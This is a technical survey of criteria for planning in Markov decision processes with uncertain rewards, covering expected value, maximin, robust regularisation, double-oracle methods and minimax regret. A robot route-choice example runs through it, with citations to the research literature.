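# Minimax regret, percentile and CVaR criteria for Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards

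## Markov decision processes whose rewards are only partly known

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices whose results depend partly on chance. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and moves the agent to a next state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action. Inventory managers, roboticists and health researchers use the model. The standard problem is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible on average. Fast algorithms solve this problem when the transition probabilities and the reward function are known.

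The reward function of an MDP is often harder to specify than its transition probabilities. An engineer can estimate transition probabilities by watching the system run, but *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) points out that rewards usually cannot be observed this way because they encode what a particular user wants. People find it very hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences, and an MDP requires such a number for every state and action. Users may also confuse the immediate reward of a state with how useful it is for reaching other good states. The agent therefore often has to act on partial information about the rewards, such as a range for each number or a probability distribution over many candidate reward functions.

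A policy that is excellent for one candidate reward function can be terrible for another, so the agent needs a criterion for trading the candidates off. The simplest criteria use a policy's average value over the candidates or its value under the worst of them. Minimax regret minimizes the largest shortfall between the policy and the best policy for each candidate. Percentile criteria and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which both come from finance, focus on the bad end of a probability distribution. Choosing a different criterion can lead to quite different behaviour from the same evidence.

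### Policies and occupancy frequencies

The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a), the probability of then moving to state s′ is P(s′|s,a), and the probability of starting in s is p₀(s). A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the total finite even if the process never stops. A policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(s,a). It is deterministic if it takes one action with probability 1 in each state, and randomised otherwise. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns.

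The usual way to compute a value is a recursion, in which the value of a state equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. That works well for a single reward function. With many candidates it is awkward, since the reward enters at every step and the whole calculation has to start again for each one. It helps to separate what the policy does from what the policy earns by it. Let f(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s:

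f(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. These numbers are the policy's occupancy frequencies. If one groups the discounted sum of rewards by state and action instead of by time step, the value becomes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] = Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) f(s,a) = r·f

so a policy's value is the dot product of two vectors, and only one of them depends on the reward. The dynamics sit entirely in f. An agent that has computed f once can evaluate its policy under a thousand candidate rewards with a thousand dot products.

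Not every vector f is achievable. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere, so for every state s′

Σₐ f(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) f(s,a), with f ≥ 0.

Conversely, every f that meets these conditions comes from a policy, which can be recovered by dividing: π(s,a) = f(s,a) / Σₐ′ f(s,a′). In states that the policy never reaches, the ratio is undefined and any action will do. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) builds on this one-to-one match between randomised policies and occupancy frequencies. The conditions are linear, so the achievable vectors form a polytope F, a region with flat faces and finitely many corners. Finding the best policy for a known reward is then a linear program over F. Since F is convex, a mixture of two achievable vectors is also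 achievable, which matters when an agent wants to hedge.

Rewards rarely vary freely across every state and action. Brown and colleagues write r = Φw, where the matrix Φ lists a few features of each state and action, and the vector w holds their weights. A policy's value is then the dot product of the weights and its discounted feature counts, and the number of unknowns falls from one per state-action pair to one per feature.

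The crossing example has a single unknown weight, which is enough to show how the criteria differ. A robot has to reach a goal and can either cut across some grass or stay on the road. The shortcut would be worth 10 if the grass did not matter. Each grass cell gives a reward of w, and the discounted count of grass cells on the shortcut is 10, so the shortcut is worth 10 + 10w. The road touches no grass and is worth 4. The designer did not say how much the user minds tyre tracks on the grass, and w is known only to lie between −3 and 0.

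### The best achievable value as a function of the reward

If r is the true reward, the most that any policy can earn is

V*(r) = max over f in F of r·f.

Each policy's value is a linear function of r, and V* is the upper envelope of these functions. A linear function over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners of F correspond to deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many, so V* is piecewise linear. It is also convex. Let r = θr₁ + (1−θ)r₂ be a blend of two rewards, with θ between 0 and 1. For any policy, r·f = θ r₁·f + (1−θ) r₂·f, where r₁·f ≤ V*(r₁) and r₂·f ≤ V*(r₂). So V*(r) ≤ θV*(r₁) + (1−θ)V*(r₂).

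In the crossing example, V* is the larger of 10 + 10w and 4. It stays at 4 from w = −3 to w = −0.6, where the routes tie, and then rises to 10 at w = 0. At the midpoint, w = −1.5, the optimal value is 4, while the average of the optimal values at the two ends is 7. The average is higher because a robot that knows which end is true can choose the best route for that end, which a single policy for the midpoint cannot do.

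Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, note that optimal value has the same shape in partially observable MDPs, where the agent is unsure of the state and the horizontal axis is its belief about the state. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one feasible reward. Both routes here are nondominated. A third route worth 3 + w would not be, because for every w in the range one of the other two is worth more.

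### Two ways to state what the agent does not know

A feasible reward set is one way to describe partial knowledge. It contains every reward function consistent with what the agent knows. Regan and Boutilier take it to be a bounded polytope {r : Cr ≤ d}, where each row of the matrix C and the matching entry of the vector d give one linear inequality. The inequalities come from bounds that an expert supplies, from a user's answers to questions, or from watching how someone behaves. An MDP with known dynamics and a feasible set in place of the reward is an imprecise-reward MDP. Each piece of evidence has its own feasible set, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, intersect these sets, so more evidence can shrink the resulting set but never enlarge it. If the robot's user confirms that the reward for a grass cell is at least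 −1, the interval [−3, 0] becomes [−1, 0].

The other description is a reward posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions. The agent obtains it by using Bayes' rule to update a prior on demonstrations, or on a rough proxy reward written by a designer. Brown and colleagues note that such distributions are usually available only through sampling, so in practice a posterior is often a finite list of reward functions with a weight on each. In the Bayesian version of the crossing example, the list contains w = 0 with probability 0.9 and w = −3 with probability 0.1.

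A feasible set assigns no probabilities to its members. Lazzati and Metelli describe the members as equally plausible, but this does not mean they are uniformly distributed. The shortcut beats the road only when w exceeds −0.6, which has probability 0.2 under a uniform distribution over [−3, 0] and 0.9 under the two-point posterior. Both distributions fit the interval, which gives no reason to prefer either. Lazzati and Metelli plan for the worst case because they have a set and no distribution over it.

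Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the trade-off between using a set of candidates and using a distribution over them. Using a set requires no knowledge of how likely the candidates are, but often leads to cautious policies built around cases that seldom occur. Using a distribution can account for everything the agent knows and the decision maker's attitude to risk, but often makes the policy harder to compute. They also explicitly assume that the agent selects its policy at the start and follows it whatever the true parameters turn out to be, so the robot cannot learn w partway across the lawn and turn back.

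### An unknown reward is different from an unlucky run

Two literatures apply the words "percentile" and "CVaR" to different kinds of uncertainty. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with two experiments. The first runs one policy many times in a single MDP. The totals vary because transitions and rewards are random, and this variation is internal uncertainty. The second draws several MDPs from a posterior, runs the policy many times in each, and averages the totals within each MDP. The variation between these averages is parametric uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which MDP is the true one. Brown and colleagues call the first kind of risk aleatoric and the second epistemic.

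Two percentile criteria have similar formulas but take the probability over different things. In *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, Filar, Krass and Ross (1989) start from a fully known MDP and seek a policy whose long-run average reward R reaches a target k with probability at least α, so that P(R ≥ k) ≥ α. This probability is over runs of the process. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) seek the highest y that a policy's expected return reaches with probability at least 1 − ε. If only the reward is uncertain, their condition is P(r·f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε, where the probability is over reward functions and r·f is the expected return, already averaged over runs.

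CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, is also used in two senses. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits Bäuerle and Ott with the pioneering treatment of discounted CVaR in 2011. There the randomness is that of single runs, and because the ordinary recursion for values fails, Bäuerle and Ott had to enlarge the state space to recover an ordinary MDP. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses CVaR with a posterior over transition and reward parameters. Without context, "percentile" and "CVaR" probably have the single-run meaning, since Ghavamzadeh and colleagues remark that value at risk, the financial name for a percentile criterion, typically refers to internal uncertainty. The criteria for uncertain rewards first take the expectation over runs, then apply the percentile or CVaR to the variation across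 reward functions.

In a variation on the crossing example, a robot knows the grass is harmless but has one chance in ten of breaking down on each crossing, which reduces its reward by 30. It earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. On a single crossing, a robot that never breaks down but holds the two-point posterior over w faces the same odds. Over a thousand crossings, however, the first robot will average close to 7 per crossing, while the second will earn either 10 every time or −20 every time. Repetition averages out the random breakdowns but not the uncertainty about w. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give this as the reason to be averse to parameter risk and neutral towards the rest. Their approach suits problems whose objective adds up many instances, such as the total inventory cost of many kinds of supplies. The argument is weaker for an agent that acts only once and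 has a great deal at stake.

An agent that guards against bad luck also needs to account for uncertainty in its model. In a driving experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a car could reach its target by a short route through hazard cells that it had seen only a few times. An agent that minimised CVaR but trusted its point estimate of the crash probability was unsafe while data on the hazard were scarce. An agent that applied the same risk measure over a set of plausible probabilities stayed safe throughout. Once the crash probability was well known, the CVaR objective alone was enough to rule out the shortcut. The unknown here was a transition probability rather than a reward, but treating an estimated reward as exact is the same mistake.

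### Regret and the two routes

Some of the criteria look at a policy's value, and others at how much better the agent could have done. The regret of a policy f under reward r is

R(f,r) = V*(r) − r·f

Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal for r. Lazzati and Metelli use the same difference as their loss for planning, without calling it regret. In online learning, "regret" often means a loss that accumulates over the rounds in which a learner picks something worse than the best option. Here the agent's policy is fixed, and regret compares it with the best policy for a given reward.

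For the crossing example it is enough to look at w = 0 and w = −3. A policy's value is linear in w, so its lowest point over the interval is at an end. Regret is a convex function minus a linear one, hence convex, so its highest point is at an end as well. The two-point posterior sits on the same two values, and one pair of tables serves both versions of the problem. The values are:

| Route | w = 0 | w = −3 |
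|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 |
| Road | 4 | 4 |

Subtracting each entry from the best entry in its column gives the regrets:

| Route | w = 0 | w = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 24 |
| Road | 6 | 0 |

Taking the road when the grass was harmless wastes 6. Taking the shortcut when the user minded the grass badly wastes 24.

The robot can also randomise at the fork, taking the shortcut with probability x and the road with probability 1 − x. The policy's occupancy frequencies and value are then averages of those for the two routes, weighted by these probabilities, so the policy is worth 4 + 6x if w = 0 and 4 − 24x if w = −3. At x = ½ and w = 0, for example, it is worth 7 on average, although any single trip earns either 10 or 4. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz treat their decision maker as neutral towards this kind of variation. Raising x by 0.1 gains 0.6 if the grass is harmless (w = 0)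 and loses 2.4 if w = −3. The robot must choose x before it sets out, knowing either the interval alone or the odds of nine to one.

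## Expected value and worst-case value

A robot that knows the odds can average over them. A policy's expected value under the reward posterior is E[r·f]. Since f does not depend on the reward, the expectation moves inside the dot product:

E[r·f] = Σₛ,ₐ E[r(s,a)] f(s,a) = r̄·f, where r̄ = E[r]

Maximising expected value is therefore an ordinary MDP problem with the mean reward r̄. An agent with a thousand sampled reward functions can average them entry by entry and run a standard solver once.

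In the crossing example, the mean of w is 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · (−3) = −0.3. At that weight, the shortcut is worth 7 and the road 4, so the robot takes the shortcut. Randomising does not help, because a policy that crosses with probability x has expected value 4 + 3x, which is highest at x = 1.

The reduction also shows that the criterion uses only the mean of the posterior. If w were −30 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the mean would still be −0.3 and the robot would still cross, although the shortcut would now have a 1% chance of being worth −290.

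Even in the original example, the robot accepts a 10% chance of −20 for a few extra points, which may seem too risky. An expected-utility theorist would reply that the number −20 is wrong. Utilities are supposed to encode a person's choices between gambles, so averaging them gives the right answer by construction. A user who prefers a certain 4 to a gamble with a 90% chance of 10 must value the bad outcome below −50, since 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · (−50) = 4. On this view, the designer should have considered a grass penalty harsher than −6 per cell, and with that penalty in the posterior, the robot that maximizes expected value would have stayed on the road.

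This reply is sound within its limits, but it relies on the numbers that users struggle to supply. The aversion may also apply to the total rather than to any single step. The utility is then a curved function u of the policy's value, and the agent has to maximise E[u(r·f)], which depends on more than the mean reward. An agent that knows only the interval [−3, 0] has no mean to use.

### Why the reduction needs known transitions

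If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, f also depends on the unknown parameters, and a policy's expected value need not equal its value at the mean parameters. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) write a policy's values as (I − γP)⁻¹r, where P and r are the transition matrix and rewards under that policy. This is linear in r but not in P. For example, a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks, and survives each step with probability p, is worth 1/(1 − γp). If γ = 0.9 and p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the machine is worth either 1 or 10, so its expected value is 5.5, but its value at the mean, p = 0.5, is about 1.8.

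Averaging over transition models can also make the best action depend on the past. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which an agent can reach a fork by two routes. At the fork, a safe action gives a reward of 5, while a risky action gives 8 under a favourable transition model and 4 under an unfavourable one. The two models have equal weight. Under the favourable model, the first route ends at a reward of 10 instead of reaching the fork, so an agent that arrives by this route should play safe, because the risky action can only give 4. The second route reaches the fork under both models, so an agent that arrives that way should take the risk, for an average reward of 6. No rule based on the current state alone does both, so this is no longer an ordinary MDP, and Xu and Mannor warn that such problems may be intractable.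 When only the reward is unknown and the agent never observes it, the agent's path gives no information about which reward model is correct.

### The worst case as a linear program

Maximin needs no probabilities. It picks the policy with the best guarantee:

max over f in F of min over r in R of r·f

where R is the feasible reward set. A maximum of a minimum is not yet a linear program, but linear-programming duality turns it into one when R is the polytope {r : Cr ≤ d}. Fix a policy f and look for a lower bound on its value. Suppose a vector y ≥ 0 satisfies Cᵀy = −f. Then every feasible r has

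r·f = −y·(Cr) ≥ −y·d

so y certifies that the policy earns at least −d·y whatever the reward. Duality guarantees that the best such certificate is exact, meaning that the largest −d·y equals the smallest r·f. The inner minimum has become a maximum, and the two maximisations merge into a single program:

maximise −d·y over f and y, subject to Cᵀy = −f, y ≥ 0 and f in F.

Xu and Mannor derive it for a separate polytope at each state, and the same step works for any bounded polytope.

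For the robot, the constraints are w ≤ 0 and −w ≤ 3. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability x crosses 10x grass cells on average. The best certificate puts weight 10x on the second constraint, which shows that the grass lowers the expected reward by at most 30x. The guarantee is therefore 4 + 6x − 30x = 4 − 24x. This is largest at x = 0, so the robot takes the road, which guarantees 4.

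Often we know only a separate interval for each reward, l(s,a) ≤ r(s,a) ≤ u(s,a). Researchers on robust MDPs call this uncertainty rectangular, because the reward of each state-action pair varies independently of the others. Since f is never negative, r·f ≥ l·f for every policy. The worst reward function is therefore l for all policies, and maximin planning is again an ordinary MDP, with l as its reward. The upper bounds don't affect the choice of policy. If the robot's user might like tyre tracks, so that w could be anywhere from −3 to 100, the shortcut could be worth 1,010, but maximin would still choose the road.

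### Coupled rewards and the double-oracle method

When the rewards constrain one another, the worst-case rewards depend on the policy. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) gives a small example. An agent chooses between two actions that each lead to a reward of 1, but either reward, though not both, may turn out to be 0. Committing to one action guarantees nothing, while choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected reward of at least ½, because at most one of the rewards can be 0.

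This is a zero-sum game between a planner that chooses f and an imagined adversary that chooses r. For a convex feasible set, Gadot and colleagues prove that the order of the choices does not matter:

max over f of min over r of r·f = min over r of V*(r)

The best guarantee is thus the minimum of the optimal-value function V*. In the crossing example, this minimum is 4, the value of the road.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, use the game to plan on a much larger scale. Their robot must cross a mapped hall while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. Each way of placing the sensors gives one vector of costs, or negative rewards, so the feasible set is a finite list r₁, …, rₖ. The linear program for such a list is to maximise z subject to z ≤ rᵢ·f for every i, with f in F. It is easy to write but hard to solve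 at this scale. On the finest grid, which has 269 by 226 cells and 16 directions of movement, one cost vector has nearly a million entries, and 32 of them take up about 236 megabytes.

The double-oracle method instead keeps two short lists, one of policies and one of rewards. Each round starts by solving the small game in which the planner and the adversary may use only what is on their lists. The solution is a mixture of policies and a mixture of rewards. A planning algorithm then finds the best of all policies against the mixture of rewards, which, by the mean-reward reduction, means solving an ordinary MDP with the averaged reward. A second routine finds the worst of all feasible rewards for the mixture of policies. The method adds the new policy and the new reward to the lists and starts the next round.

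Each round also gives upper and lower bounds on the optimal worst-case value. The upper bound is the value of the best policy against the current mixture of rewards, since no policy can guarantee more than that. The lower bound is the value of the current mixture of policies under its worst reward, since that mixture guarantees at least this much. The procedure ends because there are finitely many deterministic policies and rewards, and the two bounds are equal when neither list grows.

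The procedure takes three rounds on the crossing example. Suppose the lists start with the shortcut and w = 0. In the first round, the shortcut is the best reply to w = 0, so the upper bound is 10. The shortcut's worst reward is w = −3, so the lower bound is −20 and w = −3 joins the list. In the second round, the adversary plays w = −3 and the best reply is the road, so the upper bound drops to 4. In the third round, the planner can choose the road, which guarantees 4, so the lower bound rises to equal the upper bound.

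In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, the double-oracle method was much faster than the direct linear program. On a 54 by 45 grid with 32 sensor placements, it took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8. On a 135 by 113 grid with 92 placements, it took 18.3 seconds and the linear program took 8,713, though McMahan and colleagues attribute part of the widest gaps to the linear-programming software running short of memory. The method suits problems whose best mixtures involve only a few policies and rewards. If it had to add every policy and reward, it would be slower than solving the whole game directly.

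The adversary does not have to be real. McMahan and colleagues also describe a contest in which three judges score a welding robot, one for speed, one for power consumption and one for precision. Any judge can eliminate the robot, so its designer wants to maximize its lowest score. The method does require that the agent cannot observe the costs as it acts. If it could, the problem would become a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve.

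### Policies that may not randomise

Some organisations cannot or will not use randomised policies, and with coupled rewards that restriction makes planning much harder. Mannor, Mebel and Xu introduced a budgeted model in which at most k terminal rewards may fall from their nominal values to given worse values, and showed that the best randomised policy can be computed efficiently. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy in this model is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the process lasts only two periods.

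The proof starts from the standard hard problem of splitting 3n whole numbers into n groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a state that the process enters with probability proportional to the number. In each of these states the agent picks one of n terminal states, all worth 1, and one of them may fall to 0. In the worst case, the agent loses an amount equal to the probability of reaching its most visited terminal state. That loss is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only if the agent spreads the probability evenly, which for a deterministic policy means solving the splitting problem. A randomised policy achieves the same guarantee without solving the problem, by choosing among the n terminal states with equal probability in each state.

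For the two-period case with one deviation, Wu and colleagues give an efficient approximation algorithm whose policy achieves close to a fifth of the best worst-case value of any deterministic policy. For longer horizons and larger budgets, they show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that value unless P = NP. These difficulties do not arise with independent intervals, where the problem is an ordinary MDP and some deterministic policy is always optimal.

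### Reward robustness as regularisation

Reinforcement learning researchers often regularise the reward objective by subtracting a penalty from it. The most common version favours policies whose action choices have high entropy, meaning they are close to random. Researchers adopted it mainly to keep a learning agent exploring, but such a penalty is also a form of worst-case planning.

To see why, write each feasible reward as r₀ − δ, where r₀ is a nominal reward, or best guess, and the deviation δ comes from a set D. Then

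min over δ in D of (r₀ − δ)·f = r₀·f − Ω(f), where Ω(f) = max over δ in D of δ·f.

The worst-case value is the nominal value minus a penalty Ω. The penalty is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. For the robot, the interval [−3, 0] allows deviations of up to 1.5 from w = −1.5, so the penalty is 1.5 for each expected grass cell, or 15x. The nominal value is 4 − 9x, so the worst-case value is 4 − 24x, as before.

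Gadot and colleagues let D be a ball, so the vector of deviations over all state-action pairs has Euclidean length at most α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the penalty is then α‖f‖, and the worst deviation is αf/‖f‖, which cuts the reward most where the policy spends most of its time. A policy that spreads out its visits has a smaller ‖f‖ and therefore a smaller penalty. This effect depends on the shape of D. If every reward may instead fall independently by up to α, the penalty is α times the sum of the occupancy frequencies. That sum is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the robust policy is the same as the nominal one.

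Robust MDPs are usually solved with a recursion that takes the worst reward separately at each state. Gadot and colleagues show that this overstates the possible loss when rewards are coupled across states, because the recursion in effect replaces the true uncertainty set with the smallest set containing it in which each state's rewards vary independently. Suppose the true set is a Euclidean ball of radius α, and a policy visits four states, taking one action in each, with an occupancy frequency of 1 for each state-action pair. The policy can lose at most 2α, but the recursion gives a worst-case loss of 4α.

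When the rewards are independent across states, the penalty can be included in the standard recursion. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the rewards at each state can vary within a ball of radius α, the penalty at that state is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. The paper extends this to uncertain transitions, where the penalty also depends on the value function. On a 5 by 5 grid with both kinds of uncertainty, evaluating a policy with the penalty took 0.02 seconds. The conventional robust calculation, which solves a minimisation at every step, took 54.8 seconds and reached the same values.

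The argument also runs backwards, from a penalty to the rewards it guards against. Any well-behaved convex penalty can be rebuilt from its convex conjugate, Ω*(δ) = max over f of [δ·f − Ω(f)], as Ω(f) = max over δ of [δ·f − Ω*(δ)]. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, substitute this into the regularised objective. If the minimum and maximum then change places, the result is

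max over f of [r·f − Ω(f)] = min over δ of [V*(r − δ) + Ω*(δ)]

On the right-hand side, an adversary may change the reward by any δ but is penalised by Ω*(δ). If Ω came from a closed convex set D, Ω*(δ) is zero inside D and infinite outside, so the formula is maximin again. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a version of this for any concave objective over occupancy frequencies. They also show that the regularised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward on the right-hand side.

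Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the entropy objective equals a worst case over a set of rewards, but the set depends on the policy. A designer who has a particular feasible set in mind therefore gets no guarantee over it. Suppose the robot plans with the mean weight w = −0.3, which makes the routes worth 7 and 4, and receives an entropy bonus with coefficient 1 at the fork. It will take the shortcut with probability e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁴), about 0.95. If w is really −3, the case the designer was worried about, that policy is worth about −19.

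Brekelmans and colleagues also dispute a suggestion in Eysenbach and Levine's plots that the entropy objective is not robust even to the training reward. With finitely many actions, the entropy bonus is never negative, and it is positive whenever the policy randomises. The objective then exceeds the policy's value under the training reward, so that reward cannot belong to a set whose worst member attains the objective. Brekelmans and colleagues instead penalise the policy's divergence from a reference policy. With a uniform reference, this changes the objective only by a constant and leaves the best policy unchanged, but that constant explains the disagreement. Because the penalty is never negative, the new objective cannot exceed the policy's value under the training reward, so the set includes that reward.

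### Trading the guarantee against nominal value

Regan and Boutilier's main charge against maximin is that it produces conservative policies, which is why they prefer regret. Xu and Mannor keep the worst case but stop treating it as the only thing that matters. Their objective is a weighted sum of the value under the nominal reward and the value under the worst one:

λ r₀·f + (1 − λ) min over r in R of r·f

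Setting λ = 0 gives maximin, and λ = 1 ignores the uncertainty. The earlier duality step replaces the minimum, so the problem is still a linear program for each λ. Only the objective depends on λ, so a variant of the simplex algorithm can move from corner to corner of the feasible region and find a best policy for every λ in one pass. The designer can then see the whole trade-off curve before choosing a point on it. The number of steps can be exponential in theory, but Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

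If the robot's nominal guess is that the grass is harmless, a policy's value is 4 + 6x in the nominal case and 4 − 24x in the worst case. With weight λ on the nominal value, the weighted sum is 4 + (30λ − 24)x, so the robot takes the road for λ below 0.8 and the shortcut for λ above it. Reducing x raises the worst-case value by four points for each point of nominal value lost. At λ = 0.9 the objective is 4 + 3x, which equals the expected value under the two-point posterior. The weight acts as a probability here because w = −3 is the worst case for every policy. With coupled rewards, the worst case changes with the policy, and there may be no single posterior whose expected value matches the weighted sum for every policy.

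Xu and Mannor tried the method on a machine that costs more to run as it wears, where the operator decides when to replace it. The running costs were uncertain, especially for a worn machine. Going from the nominal policy to the maximin policy raised the nominal cost from about 16.8 to 18.8 and lowered the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7. They then tested each policy on 300 random draws of the running costs, distributed uniformly around the nominal costs. Policies close to the nominal one had low average costs but did worse on measures that weight large costs heavily. A risk-averse operator therefore had reason to move away from the nominal policy, even though the nominal model was right on average.

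## Minimax regret as a criterion

Xu and Mannor's weighted sum softens maximin, but it still scores a policy only by what that policy earns. Minimax regret scores a policy by how much more another policy would have earned under the same reward. Regan and Boutilier build it from the regret R(f,r) = V*(r) − r·f in two further steps. The maximum regret of f is its largest regret over the feasible set R:

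MR(f) = max over r in R of R(f,r)

The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

MMR = min over f in F of MR(f)

Like maximin, minimax regret is a game between the agent and an imagined adversary. After the agent commits to a policy f, the adversary chooses both a reward r and a rival policy g to maximize f's regret. The best rival is always an optimal policy for r, so it is nondominated. The added choice of a rival makes the problem harder to compute. Regan and Boutilier note that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, whereas maximin over a polytope is a linear program.

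If f* is the minimax-regret policy and δ is its maximum regret, then no policy beats f* by more than δ in expected return under any feasible reward. No other policy has a smaller bound. This guarantee does not apply if the true reward lies outside the feasible set.

In the crossing example, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability x has regret 6(1 − x) if the grass is harmless (w = 0) and 24x if w = −3. Raising x lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the maximum regret is smallest where the two are equal. Solving 6(1 − x) = 24x gives x = 0.2 and a minimax regret of 4.8. This policy is worth 5.2 if w = 0 and −0.8 if w = −3, which is 4.8 less than the better route in each case. A robot that cannot randomise takes the road, because its maximum regret is 6 and the shortcut's is 24.

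Regan and Boutilier's main claims for minimax regret are that it penalises a policy on a given reward only if another policy does better on that reward, and that it bounds the agent's loss without a prior.

### Blame only where something better was available

Suppose the robot's user might hate its noise, in which case the shortcut is worth −100 and the road, which takes longer, −101. Maximin then picks the shortcut to gain one point in a case where both routes go badly, even though 24 points are at stake if w = −3. Under minimax regret, the new case adds a regret of only 1 − x, and x stays at 0.2. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) uses the same argument to explain why infrastructure planners like regret: a scenario that ruins every plan should not determine which one is chosen.

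Maximin can also leave several options tied. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2007) describes a firm with a unit cost of 1 and one customer willing to pay up to 4. The firm must set a whole-number price without knowing its rival's. Prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all earn nothing if the rival gives its product away, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret selects 3, which always earns within ½ of what the best reply to the rival's price would earn.

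Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the worst regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost gives 0.325, the lowest possible figure. But minimax regret should do well in this test because the odds are even. With two options and two scenarios, minimax regret without randomisation always agrees with expected value at even odds. The robot's odds are nine to one, and at those odds its minimax-regret policy has an expected value of 4.6, better than the road's 4 but well below the shortcut's 7.

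Regret compares a policy with the best one available to a robot that knows w. A robot that takes the road when the grass is harmless has a regret of 6, but it could have relied on doing better only if it had known w. No single policy earns both 10 at w = 0 and 4 at w = −3, so part of the regret comes from not knowing the reward, and no choice of policy can remove it.

Regret also ignores how bad an outcome is in absolute terms. Getting 4 when 10 was achievable counts the same as getting −100 when −94 was achievable. This is reasonable if the numbers are utilities that already reflect any extra aversion to very low totals. If they are rough scores and some totals are unacceptable, maximin protects the user from those totals, but minimax regret may not.

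### Doing without a prior

For some questions, nobody has credible probabilities. Anderson and Zachary's example is whether British homes will be heated by hydrogen or by heat pumps, which depends on future governments, technology and public attitudes. They add that public bodies value a clear procedure because their decisions can determine whether individual firms succeed or fail, and a planner who picks the probabilities can be accused of favouritism.

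But someone still has to pick the feasible set, and its extremes largely take the place of probabilities in determining the policy. If the designer of the robot widens the interval for w from [−3, 0] to [−10, 0], the shortcut's worst value becomes −90 and its regret there becomes 94. The robot then crosses with probability 0.06 instead of 0.2. A designer who picks −10 "to be safe" may not notice how much this changes the policy. With a posterior, an equally cautious designer would put a little probability on −10, which would change the expected value only slightly.

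Anderson and Zachary prove that a few scenarios also determine the answer in a more general setting. If the decision is a point in an n-dimensional convex set, the regrets are quasiconvex and the solutions are unique, at most n + 1 scenarios matter. The robot chooses a single number, x, so n = 1 and two values of w determine its choice. Adding fifty more scenarios between those values would not change the policy. Anderson and Zachary argue that using minimax regret often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

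The objection is weaker when the set comes from evidence. If the user has answered questions about the grass, the endpoints of the interval come from those answers, while a prior over the interval would still be a guess. The chosen policy is also optimal under one particular prior, here odds of four to one that the grass is harmless, but nobody had to specify those odds.

### A route that the robot never takes

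Suppose someone opens a gate to a third route, straight across the lawn. It is very quick but crosses 50 grass cells, so it is worth 30 + 50w, which is 30 if the grass is harmless and −120 if w = −3. The regrets become:

| Route | w = 0 | w = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 20 | 24 |
| Road | 26 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 124 |

The best possible value at w = 0 has gone from 10 to 30, so the shortcut and the road each have 20 more regret there. A mixture of the two has regret 26 − 6x at w = 0 and 24x at w = −3. These are equal at x = 13/15, where the regret is 20.8.

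Including the lawn route in the mixture would raise the maximum regret. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two columns, the shortcut and the road both have an average regret of 20.8, and the lawn has 24.8. Any mixture that includes the lawn therefore averages more than 20.8, and its maximum regret is at least its average. So the robot never takes the lawn route, yet the open gate raises its chance of taking the shortcut from 0.2 to about 0.87. If it cannot randomise, it switches from the road, whose maximum regret is now 26, to the shortcut, whose maximum regret is 24.

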